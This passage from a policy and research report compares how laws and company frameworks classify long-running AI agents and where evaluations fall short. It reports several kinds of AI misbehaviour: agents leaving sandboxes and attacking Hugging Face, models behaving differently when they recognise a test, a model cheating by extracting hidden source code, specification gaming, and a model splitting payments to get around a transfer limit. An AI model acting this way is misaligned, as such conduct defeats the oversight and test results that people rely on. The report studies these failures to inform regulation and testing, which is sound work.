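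The examples include no error or accident rates, so they show that a large company can use such a scheme, but not that it prevents harm. The scheme also addresses only half of the present problem. It allows more capable agents more independence, which makes sense if the worry is incompetence, but greater ability is a reason for tighter limits if the worry is that an agent might break out of its sandbox.

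A hybrid for dangerous abilities would therefore need minimum safeguards in every deployment of a model that crosses a capability threshold, with further conditions for riskier uses. The version below is reconstructed from the arguments above. The developer of the example model would have to protect the model's weights, monitor customers' accounts for misuse and state which set-ups it had tested, even if it sold only a chat assistant. Whoever ran the coding agent would also have to test whether the agent's isolation held against that model. An unattended agent with internet access would need narrow credentials, a limit on running time and a monitor that reads its whole trajectory. An operator running a thousand copies would have to control how they communicate and test them as a group.

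This arrangement helps because its two halves fail in different ways. If the developer underestimates the model, an unattended agent still has limited credentials. If a customer removes those limits, the developer may still notice misuse through the account. But the arrangement costs more than either approach alone, and an operator could evade a limit on the number of agents by splitting a thousand into ten groups of a hundred. It also gives little protection once the weights are public, because an attacker running a private copy has no reason to follow the conditions. For open-weight models, nearly all the protection would have to come from the decision about whether to release them and from the defences of potential targets.

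## How laws and company frameworks classify these systems

Lawmakers and AI companies had to decide how to classify models before anyone had settled how to combine capability with deployment. Most laws start with the amount of computation used to train a model, while most companies start with what it can do. Both usually assess autonomy and tool access only once the rules apply.

### The European Union's training threshold

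The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for the systems that contain them. Its strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class meant for the few models capable enough to cause harm across the Union. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

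The law presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it learned from. A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens would land just over the line, at 1.08 × 10^25.

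A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The Commission's *Article 52* page adds that the developer can argue against the classification. The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, left it at 10^25.

The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason should therefore count toward the threshold. Since the reasoning it later does for users is not counted, a developer could raise the limit on that reasoning a hundredfold without getting closer to the threshold.

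The Commission can still decide to place a smaller model in the class. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors to consider, such as the model's size, training data and number of users. Point (e) covers the model's abilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can access. In its published FAQ, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for such a decision. The Commission can therefore put a model under the strictest rules because of how independently it works, though the Act doesn't define how much independence is enough.

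The Commission adds that the Act's definitions of models and systems already cover AI agents, so agents are not a separate category. An agent counts as a high-risk system if its intended use falls in a listed area such as recruitment, credit or critical infrastructure. This part of the Act does classify systems by deployment, but based more on their purpose than on their permissions. It may therefore not cover a coding agent that can delete a company's database, even though it likely covers a simple program that ranks job applicants.

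The EU has also delayed these rules. The start date for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, details the duties for models with systemic risk. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

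The Code tells developers to look for three broad sources of risk:

| Source of risk | Meaning | Entries most relevant to long-running agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Operating autonomously, long-horizon planning, using tools, evading human oversight |
| Propensities | What the model tends to do | Acting against human intent, disregarding the law, colluding with other AI systems |
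| Affordances and context | What its configuration and surroundings allow | Access to tools and computing power, running at scale, level of human oversight, weak security |

Together, these cover most of what went wrong at Hugging Face. The list does not include long chains of reasoning or self-correction by name. Its entry for "self-reasoning" refers to a model's ability to reason about itself, for example to work out that someone is evaluating it.

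Signatories must always assess four specified risks, including loss of control. The Code defines this as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That is broader than Bengio and colleagues' definition, because an agent that keeps leaving its sandbox against instructions could arguably meet the Code's definition even if its operator can stop it at any time.

The Code also requires developers to test models with harnesses, tools and a suitable amount of inference compute. The tests must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and must match how developers expect customers to use it. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by inference compute or by what the model has access to. A company that let its agents run ten times longer might therefore have to test them again.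 But each company chooses its own trigger points and only has to describe and justify them.

This helps only with models already in the class. The Code applies only to developers, so a firm that connects someone else's model to its payment system has no duties under it.

The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one to some leading developers about safety, security and monitoring, and the other to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 reports instead that the Commission is reviewing the safety measures of more than 30 companies, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.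 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control. That claim is still untested, because a request for information is only a first step.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the EU's. That total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications. The main duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents, and summarize for the state the risks they find in their internal use of the models.

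SB 53 includes autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, but not in its criteria for which models it covers. The definition covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A persistent agent might evade control or carry out an unsupervised attack, but none of the agent incidents described earlier caused harm close to that scale.

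New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and a similar test of company size. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, referred to persistence more directly. It counted a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested as a safety incident, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

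Both states therefore use training compute and company size to decide which companies must comply, and mention autonomy when describing possible harms. The penalties are small by European standards. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the AI Act allows fines of up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

### When inference stands in for training

Training thresholds are based on the assumption that a model with more training compute is more capable. Ord (2025) explains how inference compute weakens that assumption in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for GovAI. The consequences depend on where a company uses the inference compute.

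In the first case, the company spends the extra compute at deployment, when the model is working for users. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27. The reasoning can be written as

E = T · g^(1/r)

where T is the actual training compute, g is how many times more inference compute the model gets, and E is the training compute of an equally able model without the extra inference. The exchange rate, r, is the number of tenfold increases in inference that replace one tenfold increase in training. Ord's example implies an r of about 1.3.

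Ord takes the conversion rate from earlier work by Epoch AI, which found that 10 times more inference was equivalent to 3 to 10 times more training. At the lower end, 10,000 times more inference would be equivalent to only about 80 times more training. The model in his example would then perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

Using more computation at deployment also limits how widely a model can be used. If every task takes 100 times more computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stolen weights become less valuable to someone who wants to run a large business on them, because the thief still has to pay for inference. But someone who wants help with a single weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks. That person might be able to afford 100,000 times more computation for each task, and more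 models would then be good enough.

In the second case, the company spends the extra inference during training. It lets a model reason at length, then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. The final program was rated 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without the search it was still rated 3,055, because training had built some of the search's strength into the model. Ord doesn't know whether this would work for language models, and noted in October 2025 that no company had visibly succeeded with it.

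The EU's threshold would count this computation, since it happens before deployment. Ord worries that the duties begin only when a developer puts the model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve its internal models without outsiders knowing. The Code and SB 53 reduce this problem a little. Signatories of the Code agree to assess risks during development as well, and California receives summaries about internal use. Neither requires a company to tell the public what its unreleased models can do.

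### Three gaps and three repairs

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, divides the problem into three gaps and proposes a remedy for each.

The first gap is that a model below a training threshold can match leading models if it reasons for longer. DeepSeek's R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set. R1 is good evidence against the threshold but weaker evidence against the Act as a whole, because a model that matches the best available has high-impact capabilities by definition, however little computation it took to train. But somebody first has to notice and prove that such a model qualifies, whereas the Act automatically presumes that models above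 the threshold do.

The second gap arises when a company tests a model at one inference budget and then sells it with a larger one. The proposed remedy is to test for dangerous abilities at the largest budget on offer. The Code's rule that tests should match expected use already partly covers this, but an explicit requirement would be easier to check because people can disagree about what use is "expected".

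The third gap is that auditors often can't see a model's reasoning. Even visible reasoning may not show what led to the answer. Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies keep full records of reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request, but accepts that these records are useful only if they reflect the model's real computation. The proposals don't cover distillation, where a small model learns from a large one's answers. The abstract of *The Inference Gap* extends the criticism to companies' own scaling policies.

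Caparelli Piochi argues that agents make all three gaps worse, because one task can involve hundreds of model calls. That is plausible, but the poster's claim that inference compute can then far exceed training compute is too strong. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which takes about 74 billion operations. A run of 100 million tokens, as in AISI's largest tests, would take around 7 × 10^18 operations, and training took about half a million times as many. The claim can hold only for a very large number of runs combined.

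### Whether the thresholds survive

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested Ord's argument against public benchmark results. The work came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has a stake in whether thresholds work because it has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports that each tenfold reduction in training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as much. The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, but both figures fall within the range from earlier research. Tokens are also an imperfect measure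 of computation, since a smaller model does less computation per token.

From this and the limits of inference scaling, Ruiloba Portilla concludes that Ord's worry about deployment is weaker than it seemed. But the exchange rate doesn't support that conclusion. At a rate of 1.4, using 10,000 times more inference is equivalent to about 720 times more training, which would take Ord's 10^24 model to roughly 7 × 10^26, nearly his original figure. The strength of Ord's worry therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model can make good use of 10,000 times more inference.

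Ruiloba Portilla has better evidence here. In each half-year period since 2024, scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given token budget. The benefit of more training compute varies by task. Of two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger took nine times as much compute to train. It gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of using tools in customer service.

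On most of the tests, newer models could also use more tokens before they stopped improving, so the limit on gains from extra tokens, which helps keep training-compute thresholds useful today, may be higher next year. The analysis does not cover making repeated attempts and selecting the best, which Ruiloba Portilla names as a subject for later study. This is probably the most important kind of inference scaling for break-ins, because success is easy to recognise. Most of the data come from science and mathematics tests, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate.

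Ruiloba Portilla finds Ord's argument about inference during training harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly build models that are small for their training budget and therefore cheap to run. The cost of running one set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Cheap inference would make it easier to produce reasoning for the next model to learn from. This evidence shows that the conditions for Ord's loop are in place, but it can't show whether any company is running it.

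A training threshold is still an easy way to find the few developers that need watching, because the most capable models still use a lot of training compute. But the threshold is a poor measure of what any one model can do, particularly for someone willing to spend heavily on a few tasks. Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or relying more on tests of what models can do with large inference budgets. He notes that the EU could switch to classifying models by ability under its present law, but California could not.

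### What companies track

The leading companies already classify mainly by ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds in three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts long-range autonomy on a separate list of research categories, which have no thresholds and trigger no set safeguards. To become a tracked category, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The "net new" requirement is close to the idea of marginal risk.

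Autonomy still affects the classification because OpenAI includes it in its cybersecurity levels. A model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, with tools and without human help. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour would be unlikely to do that. Long reasoning and self-correction therefore affect the classification to the extent that they make attacks succeed.

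After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules. The incident is a good reason to give long-range autonomy its own thresholds. The tracked categories are based on how much harm a model could do, but the agents at Hugging Face also showed a tendency to stray from their assigned task.

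Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include something like a time horizon. In versions from 2024 and 2025, a model reached a checkpoint for further testing if it could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic also promised a new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, because it had no better way to measure them. This accounts only crudely for those improvements, but it doesn't depend on training compute.

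Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies more on regular risk reports and drops the earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. One of its categories, high-stakes sabotage opportunities, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and in secret. Because the category depends on where a model is used as well as what it can do, the same model could qualify inside Anthropic's own research operation but not in a customer's chat window.

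Google DeepMind moved away from a general autonomy category. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves, but later versions dropped it. The September 2025 version has levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to what it calls instrumental reasoning, which it assesses by whether a model understands its situation and can avoid oversight well enough to undermine human control. A model that can reason for days about a mathematics problem could still be far below that level.

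### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. When OpenAI introduced its High and Critical levels, it said that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could introduce unprecedented routes. By that definition, Astra may open a new route to harm, which is the first of the four tests of newness. But OpenAI based the designation on Astra's skill at cyberattacks, and has not claimed that long reasoning and self-correction form a dangerous class in themselves.

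The designation led to conditions on deployment. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. This is a working example of the hybrid described earlier, with conditions that vary by user.

It also has that hybrid's weaknesses. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, judged whether Astra had reached them, and chose the restrictions. The rating covers what Astra can do to a network but gives little guidance on how long an agent should run unattended or which credentials it should hold.

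### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under their proposal, called entity-based regulation, a company would have duties because of its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. The regulator would look at how the company manages risk across everything it does, including security, internal use and models it never releases.

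This avoids the threshold problem, because a large developer stays covered however it divides its computation between training and inference. It would also suit the Hugging Face case, because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which a rule that applied only at release would have missed. Ord thinks the case for this approach may be stronger because outsiders know little about internal models. SB 53 already includes part of the idea in its revenue test, but the law still applies only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

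The main weakness of entity-based rules is that spending is a poor guide to danger outside the largest companies. A small firm can download an open-weight model, build a good harness and run thousands of agents while spending far less than the threshold. The rules could require the original developer to consider this before publishing the weights, but they would do little to constrain the firm that runs the agents. They also don't directly limit what an agent may do, so they would need to be combined with limits on tools and permissions.

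| Scheme | Main trigger | How autonomy or tool access counts | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10^25 FLOP of training, evidence of high-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision | Can be decisive for a Commission decision; developers must assess both | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations of training; for the main duties, also over $500 million in revenue | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Published framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risks |
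| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Not part of the trigger | Published safety measures and incident reports within 72 hours |
| OpenAI (2025 version) | High or Critical ability in three tracked categories | Part of the cybersecurity levels; long-range autonomy is only a research category | Safeguards before deployment, and at Critical also during development |
| Anthropic (version 3) | Dangerous abilities, in one category combined with access and reliance | Part of the sabotage category | Risk reports and safeguards |
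| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | Critical levels of ability in several fields | No general autonomy level; ability to escape oversight counts | Security and deployment measures |
| Entity-based proposal | Characteristics of the company, such as research spending | Not part of the trigger | Oversight of the whole company |

None of these schemes has a separate category for systems that combine long reasoning, self-correction and tool use. Anthropic's sabotage category comes closest because it considers both independent action and access, but it would also cover an equally independent system that didn't correct its own mistakes.

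## What current tests miss, and what evidence would settle the question

Most of these schemes depend on tests of what a model can do. The fifth premise in the case for a new threat category is that tests built for earlier models miss the danger. OpenAI's evaluations support this premise, since they missed the failures of its long-running model. But a test can miss a danger because it ends too soon, because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or because the model's abilities exceed what the test can measure. Evaluators can fix some of these problems with more money and time, without a new threat category.

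### Short tests of long-running agents

Published results usually come from small token budgets. According to McFadyen and colleagues, typical limits are 64,000 tokens a question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and a million on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. They raised these limits to 5 million and 10 million, respectively, and let models keep submitting new answers. Newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. Comparing model generations at one small budget may therefore understate how fast they are improving.

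A limit on the number of actions can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that most models stopped improving on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, after about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash was still solving more of them after 800. But a larger budget didn't meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive work. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that much larger token budgets barely helped one of its models on Cybench. So evaluators have to find the budget at which each model stops improving.

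Testing what an agent tends to do is harder, because misbehaviour may be rare or start late. The agents' attack on Hugging Face came about four days after OpenAI launched the first of them, while the median run in AISI's hardest simulation lasted 15 hours. Tests can also include too few runs. If an agent takes an unauthorised action in 3% of runs, an evaluator who makes 100 independent runs still has about a 5% chance of seeing none. Seeing no misbehaviour in 100 runs is therefore compatible with 600 misbehaving agents out of 20,000.

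### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent measurement of whether models can tell a test from real use. It uses 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work, such as coding sessions that users had shared. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether it seemed to serve a practical purpose or to measure performance.

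The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling tests from real use. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each closed family did best, although Anthropic's oldest model was also its smallest. Both style and content affected the ratings, since every model in one comparison rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

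Li and colleagues measured models' ability to recognise a test by asking them directly. Models mention the possibility of a test much less often when they aren't asked. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of their written reasoning traces in every condition. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. The true rates of recognition could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

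A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' reasoning. This changed how often the models acted covertly, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Later studies differ on how general the effect is. According to a summary in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one team found that awareness of being tested had little influence on open-weight reasoning models, while another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

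Suppose a model recognises 80% of its test runs and always behaves well in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of the others. The evaluator would measure a violation rate of 1%, but the rate in real use would be 5% if the model never suspected a test there. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid with real people.

A model's recognition that it is being tested therefore makes results less certain, but doesn't show that the hidden danger is larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It also describes a partial remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it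 did with real users. An outside evaluator can't do this with a closed model unless the company provides access to the model's internals.

### Measures at their ceiling

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol shows what happens when a model outgrows its test. METR (2026) published three estimates of the model's 50% horizon, which differ only in how they treat its attempts to cheat, such as extracting the hidden source code:

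| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

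The estimates are so far apart because the test contains few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the informative long tasks. The shortage also affects estimates for models that don't cheat. Lee points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, too wide to show whether progress had sped up. The longer tasks that METR added in November should help.

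Whether to count cheating as failure or success depends on the question. An employer who wants honest work should count it as failure. Someone estimating the danger from an attacker has some reason to count it as success, since an attacker can use any method that works. But exploiting a fault in a test shows only that the model can exploit that fault, and may be weak evidence of whether it could do the 16-hour task. The cheating is better evidence about the model's persistence than about its time horizon.

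A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses that METR's tasks involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. After his own adjustments, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. His estimates from benchmark trends are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Premise 5 is therefore too simple if it means that tests always understate these models' abilities. Tests may understate what an attacker can achieve with a large budget and overstate how well the same model does ordinary work.

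### Jumps that come from the measure

A sudden rise in a score may come from how evaluators measure success. If a task has 70 steps and every step has to be right, the earlier formula gives an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps about a 0.06% chance of finishing. At 99% per step, the chance is 49%. If per-step success rises steadily from 90% to 99% over two years, an evaluator who records only finished tasks will see almost no completions for most of that time and then a surge.

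This effect is central to an older dispute. In 2022, researchers reported "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the metric. In arithmetic, for example, an answer counted only if every digit was right, so steady improvement on each digit produced a late jump in the score. With partial credit, scores rose much more smoothly. But Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, even under smoother metrics, models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point.

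Some jumps in test scores are measurement errors. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a cybersecurity quiz that limited each answer to five tokens. The service running the model accepted no limit below 16, so it returned an error message for all 2,189 questions. The marking software searched those messages for the letters A to D and occasionally found one that matched the right answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, the score was 81.4%.

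A jump from all-or-nothing scoring can still be a real jump in harm, because the victim of a break-in cares whether the attacker finishes. But evaluators could have predicted it by measuring the steps, so it is weak evidence for an unpredicted jump, one of the four tests of newness. AISI's headline result on Zero Energy is an all-or-nothing count, so how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed would be better evidence of how surprising GPT-6.2 Astra's success was.

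Graded measures, which give a slightly better model a slightly better score, help with both jumps and ceilings. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one that METR has tried. Agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 for each run, and METR compares their results with what people achieve for the same money. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

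### An experiment with eight conditions

The case for a new category concerns a combination of abilities, so the evidence has to separate the effect of the combination from the effects of its parts. The following design is a proposal that uses methods evaluators already have. It takes one model, leaves its weights unchanged and varies three things:

- Reasoning budget. The model can write a little or a lot before each action.
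- Opportunity to self-correct. Either the model's first attempt at each step stands, or it sees what happened and can revise.
- Tool access. Either the model only writes out what it would do, or it acts through tools in a sealed simulation.

Two settings for each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. Every condition uses the same tasks and clear instructions about what is off limits. Some of the tasks should have no permitted solution, because agents given impossible tasks drove much of the Hugging Face incident. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the simulation to avoid what happened in AISI's test, where an agent found files left by an earlier one.

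Self-correction is the hardest of the three to control. Nobody can fully prevent a model from repairing mistakes in its reasoning before it acts, so the experiment varies only the opportunity to repair them afterwards. Revising uses tokens, so if every condition had the same small token budget, an agent that was allowed to revise might run out. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the reasoning in each call separately from the length of the whole run.

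The researchers would record whether the agent completed the dangerous task and whether it attempted anything its instructions ruled out. People need to check a good share of the labels for forbidden attempts, because *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found that AI judges often overlooked unsafe behaviour when an agent carried out an unsafe request without openly agreeing to it. *AgentBoundary* (2026) already crosses factors in this way, independently varying how risky an action looks and whether the agent is allowed to take it, while keeping the tools and workflow the same.

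Comparing the rates of rare events takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate, researchers need about 430 runs in each of the two conditions. Eight conditions of that size would cost about $580,000 if every run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. A large AI company or a government institute could afford that, and runs without tools should be cheaper.

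### Interactions and the scale of measurement

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Whether an experiment finds an interaction can depend on the scale. The numbers in this table are invented, apart from the arithmetic that turns the middle column into the last one:

| Condition | Success at each step | Success at a 70-step task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 90% | 0.06% |
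| More reasoning only | 93% | 0.6% |
| Self-correction only | 96% | 5.7% |
| Both | 99% | 49% |

When measured on single steps, more reasoning adds 3 percentage points, self-correction adds 6, and the two together add 9, so there is no interaction. On whole tasks, adding the two separate gains would give about 6%, but the real figure is 49%, which is a large interaction. Whether the same agents show an interaction therefore depends on whether a test measures single steps or whole tasks.

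Both scales are valid. People preparing for attacks need to know how many will succeed, so success on whole tasks matters. Research on whether reasoning and self-correction combine into something new should also look at single steps, because a large effect on whole tasks may come only from success rates multiplying across steps. The researchers should choose their scales before they see the results, so that neither side can pick the scale that suits it. They would also need more runs, since testing for an interaction takes two to four times as many runs in each condition as testing for a difference of the same size between two rates.

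### What each side should predict

Nobody in the debate seems to have published predictions for such an experiment, so the predictions here are reconstructions. Supporters of a new category should expect far more unauthorised actions when all three factors are present than the results from the other seven conditions would suggest, even when measured per step. They should also expect agents in that condition to do different things, such as searching for new routes after a refusal, even when the task has a permitted solution and the instructions are clear.

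If the sceptics are right, the results of the full combination should be predictable from the simpler conditions on a suitable scale, and unauthorised attempts should rise roughly in line with ability. If it is better to classify systems by deployment, tool access and unclear limits should explain most of the difference, with reasoning and self-correction adding little.

An interaction alone would not settle whether these models are a new threat category. A burglar may need both a ladder and an open upstairs window, but that combination doesn't make the burglary a new class of crime. Some interaction is also certain before any testing, because a model without tools can't break into anything, however long it reasons.

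To test whether the combination needs a different response, the researchers could repeat the full condition with different safeguards, such as narrower permissions, a monitor that checks each action, and a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. If narrower permissions work as well as they do in the simpler conditions, the sceptics are right that stricter use of old measures is enough. If only the trajectory monitor works, and the simpler conditions don't need it, supporters would have evidence, which they now lack, that the combination needs a different response.

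An experiment that keeps a model's weights fixed can't test whether the training itself is a cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It measured how often each model gamed its task by doing something unintended that scored well. The rate rose by between 32% and 170% after the training. The eight conditions would therefore have to be repeated with several models, preferably including pairs like these.

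### Studies that cover part of the design

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied reasoning effort with the weights fixed. In one setting, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was an empty file, and the model could score well by inventing a summary for it. Across eight settings, all six models gamed their tasks more at high than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. Two Claude models logged fewer invalid sales to meet a quota when they reasoned for longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more.

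In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested the effect of tool access on two older open models. They asked the models to move money under rules that banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting a payment to get around that limit. In one example, the model refused to send $2,000 when it had no tools, but sent $1,000 twice when it had them. With tools, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rules in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded.

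The comparison is weaker than it looks from those figures, because a model without tools could only recommend a forbidden transfer, not make one. Llama 3.1 never recommended one, but Mistral 7B did in up to 18% of cases, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that both models complied perfectly. A fair test would judge the plans written by models without tools by the same standard as the actions of models with tools.

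McFadyen and colleagues come closest to the full design. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they varied the token budget and told models either whether each answer was right or only that it had been saved. Feedback on correctness helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a software repair benchmark.

| Study | What it varied | What it measured | What it left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Token budget, and feedback outside cybersecurity | Success at tasks | Unauthorised actions; the same task with and without tools |
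| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning effort | Gaming of the task | Separate control of tools and self-correction |
| Yu and colleagues | Tool access | Forbidden transfers | Reasoning budget and self-correction |

These studies have comparable data on success at dangerous tasks for only two of the eight conditions. Both come from the cyberattack tests, where models had tools and feedback, with either a small or a large budget. Comparable data are missing for the two conditions with tools but no chance to revise, and for all four without tools. For unauthorised actions, some comparisons vary a single factor, but no set of tasks covers all eight conditions. None of the three studies measured both outcomes on the same runs.

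### Incidents per agent-hour

Even a perfect experiment would take place in a simulation. Evidence from real use could show how often trouble occurs, provided that somebody sets the incidents against running time:

incident rate = number of incidents / total agent-hours

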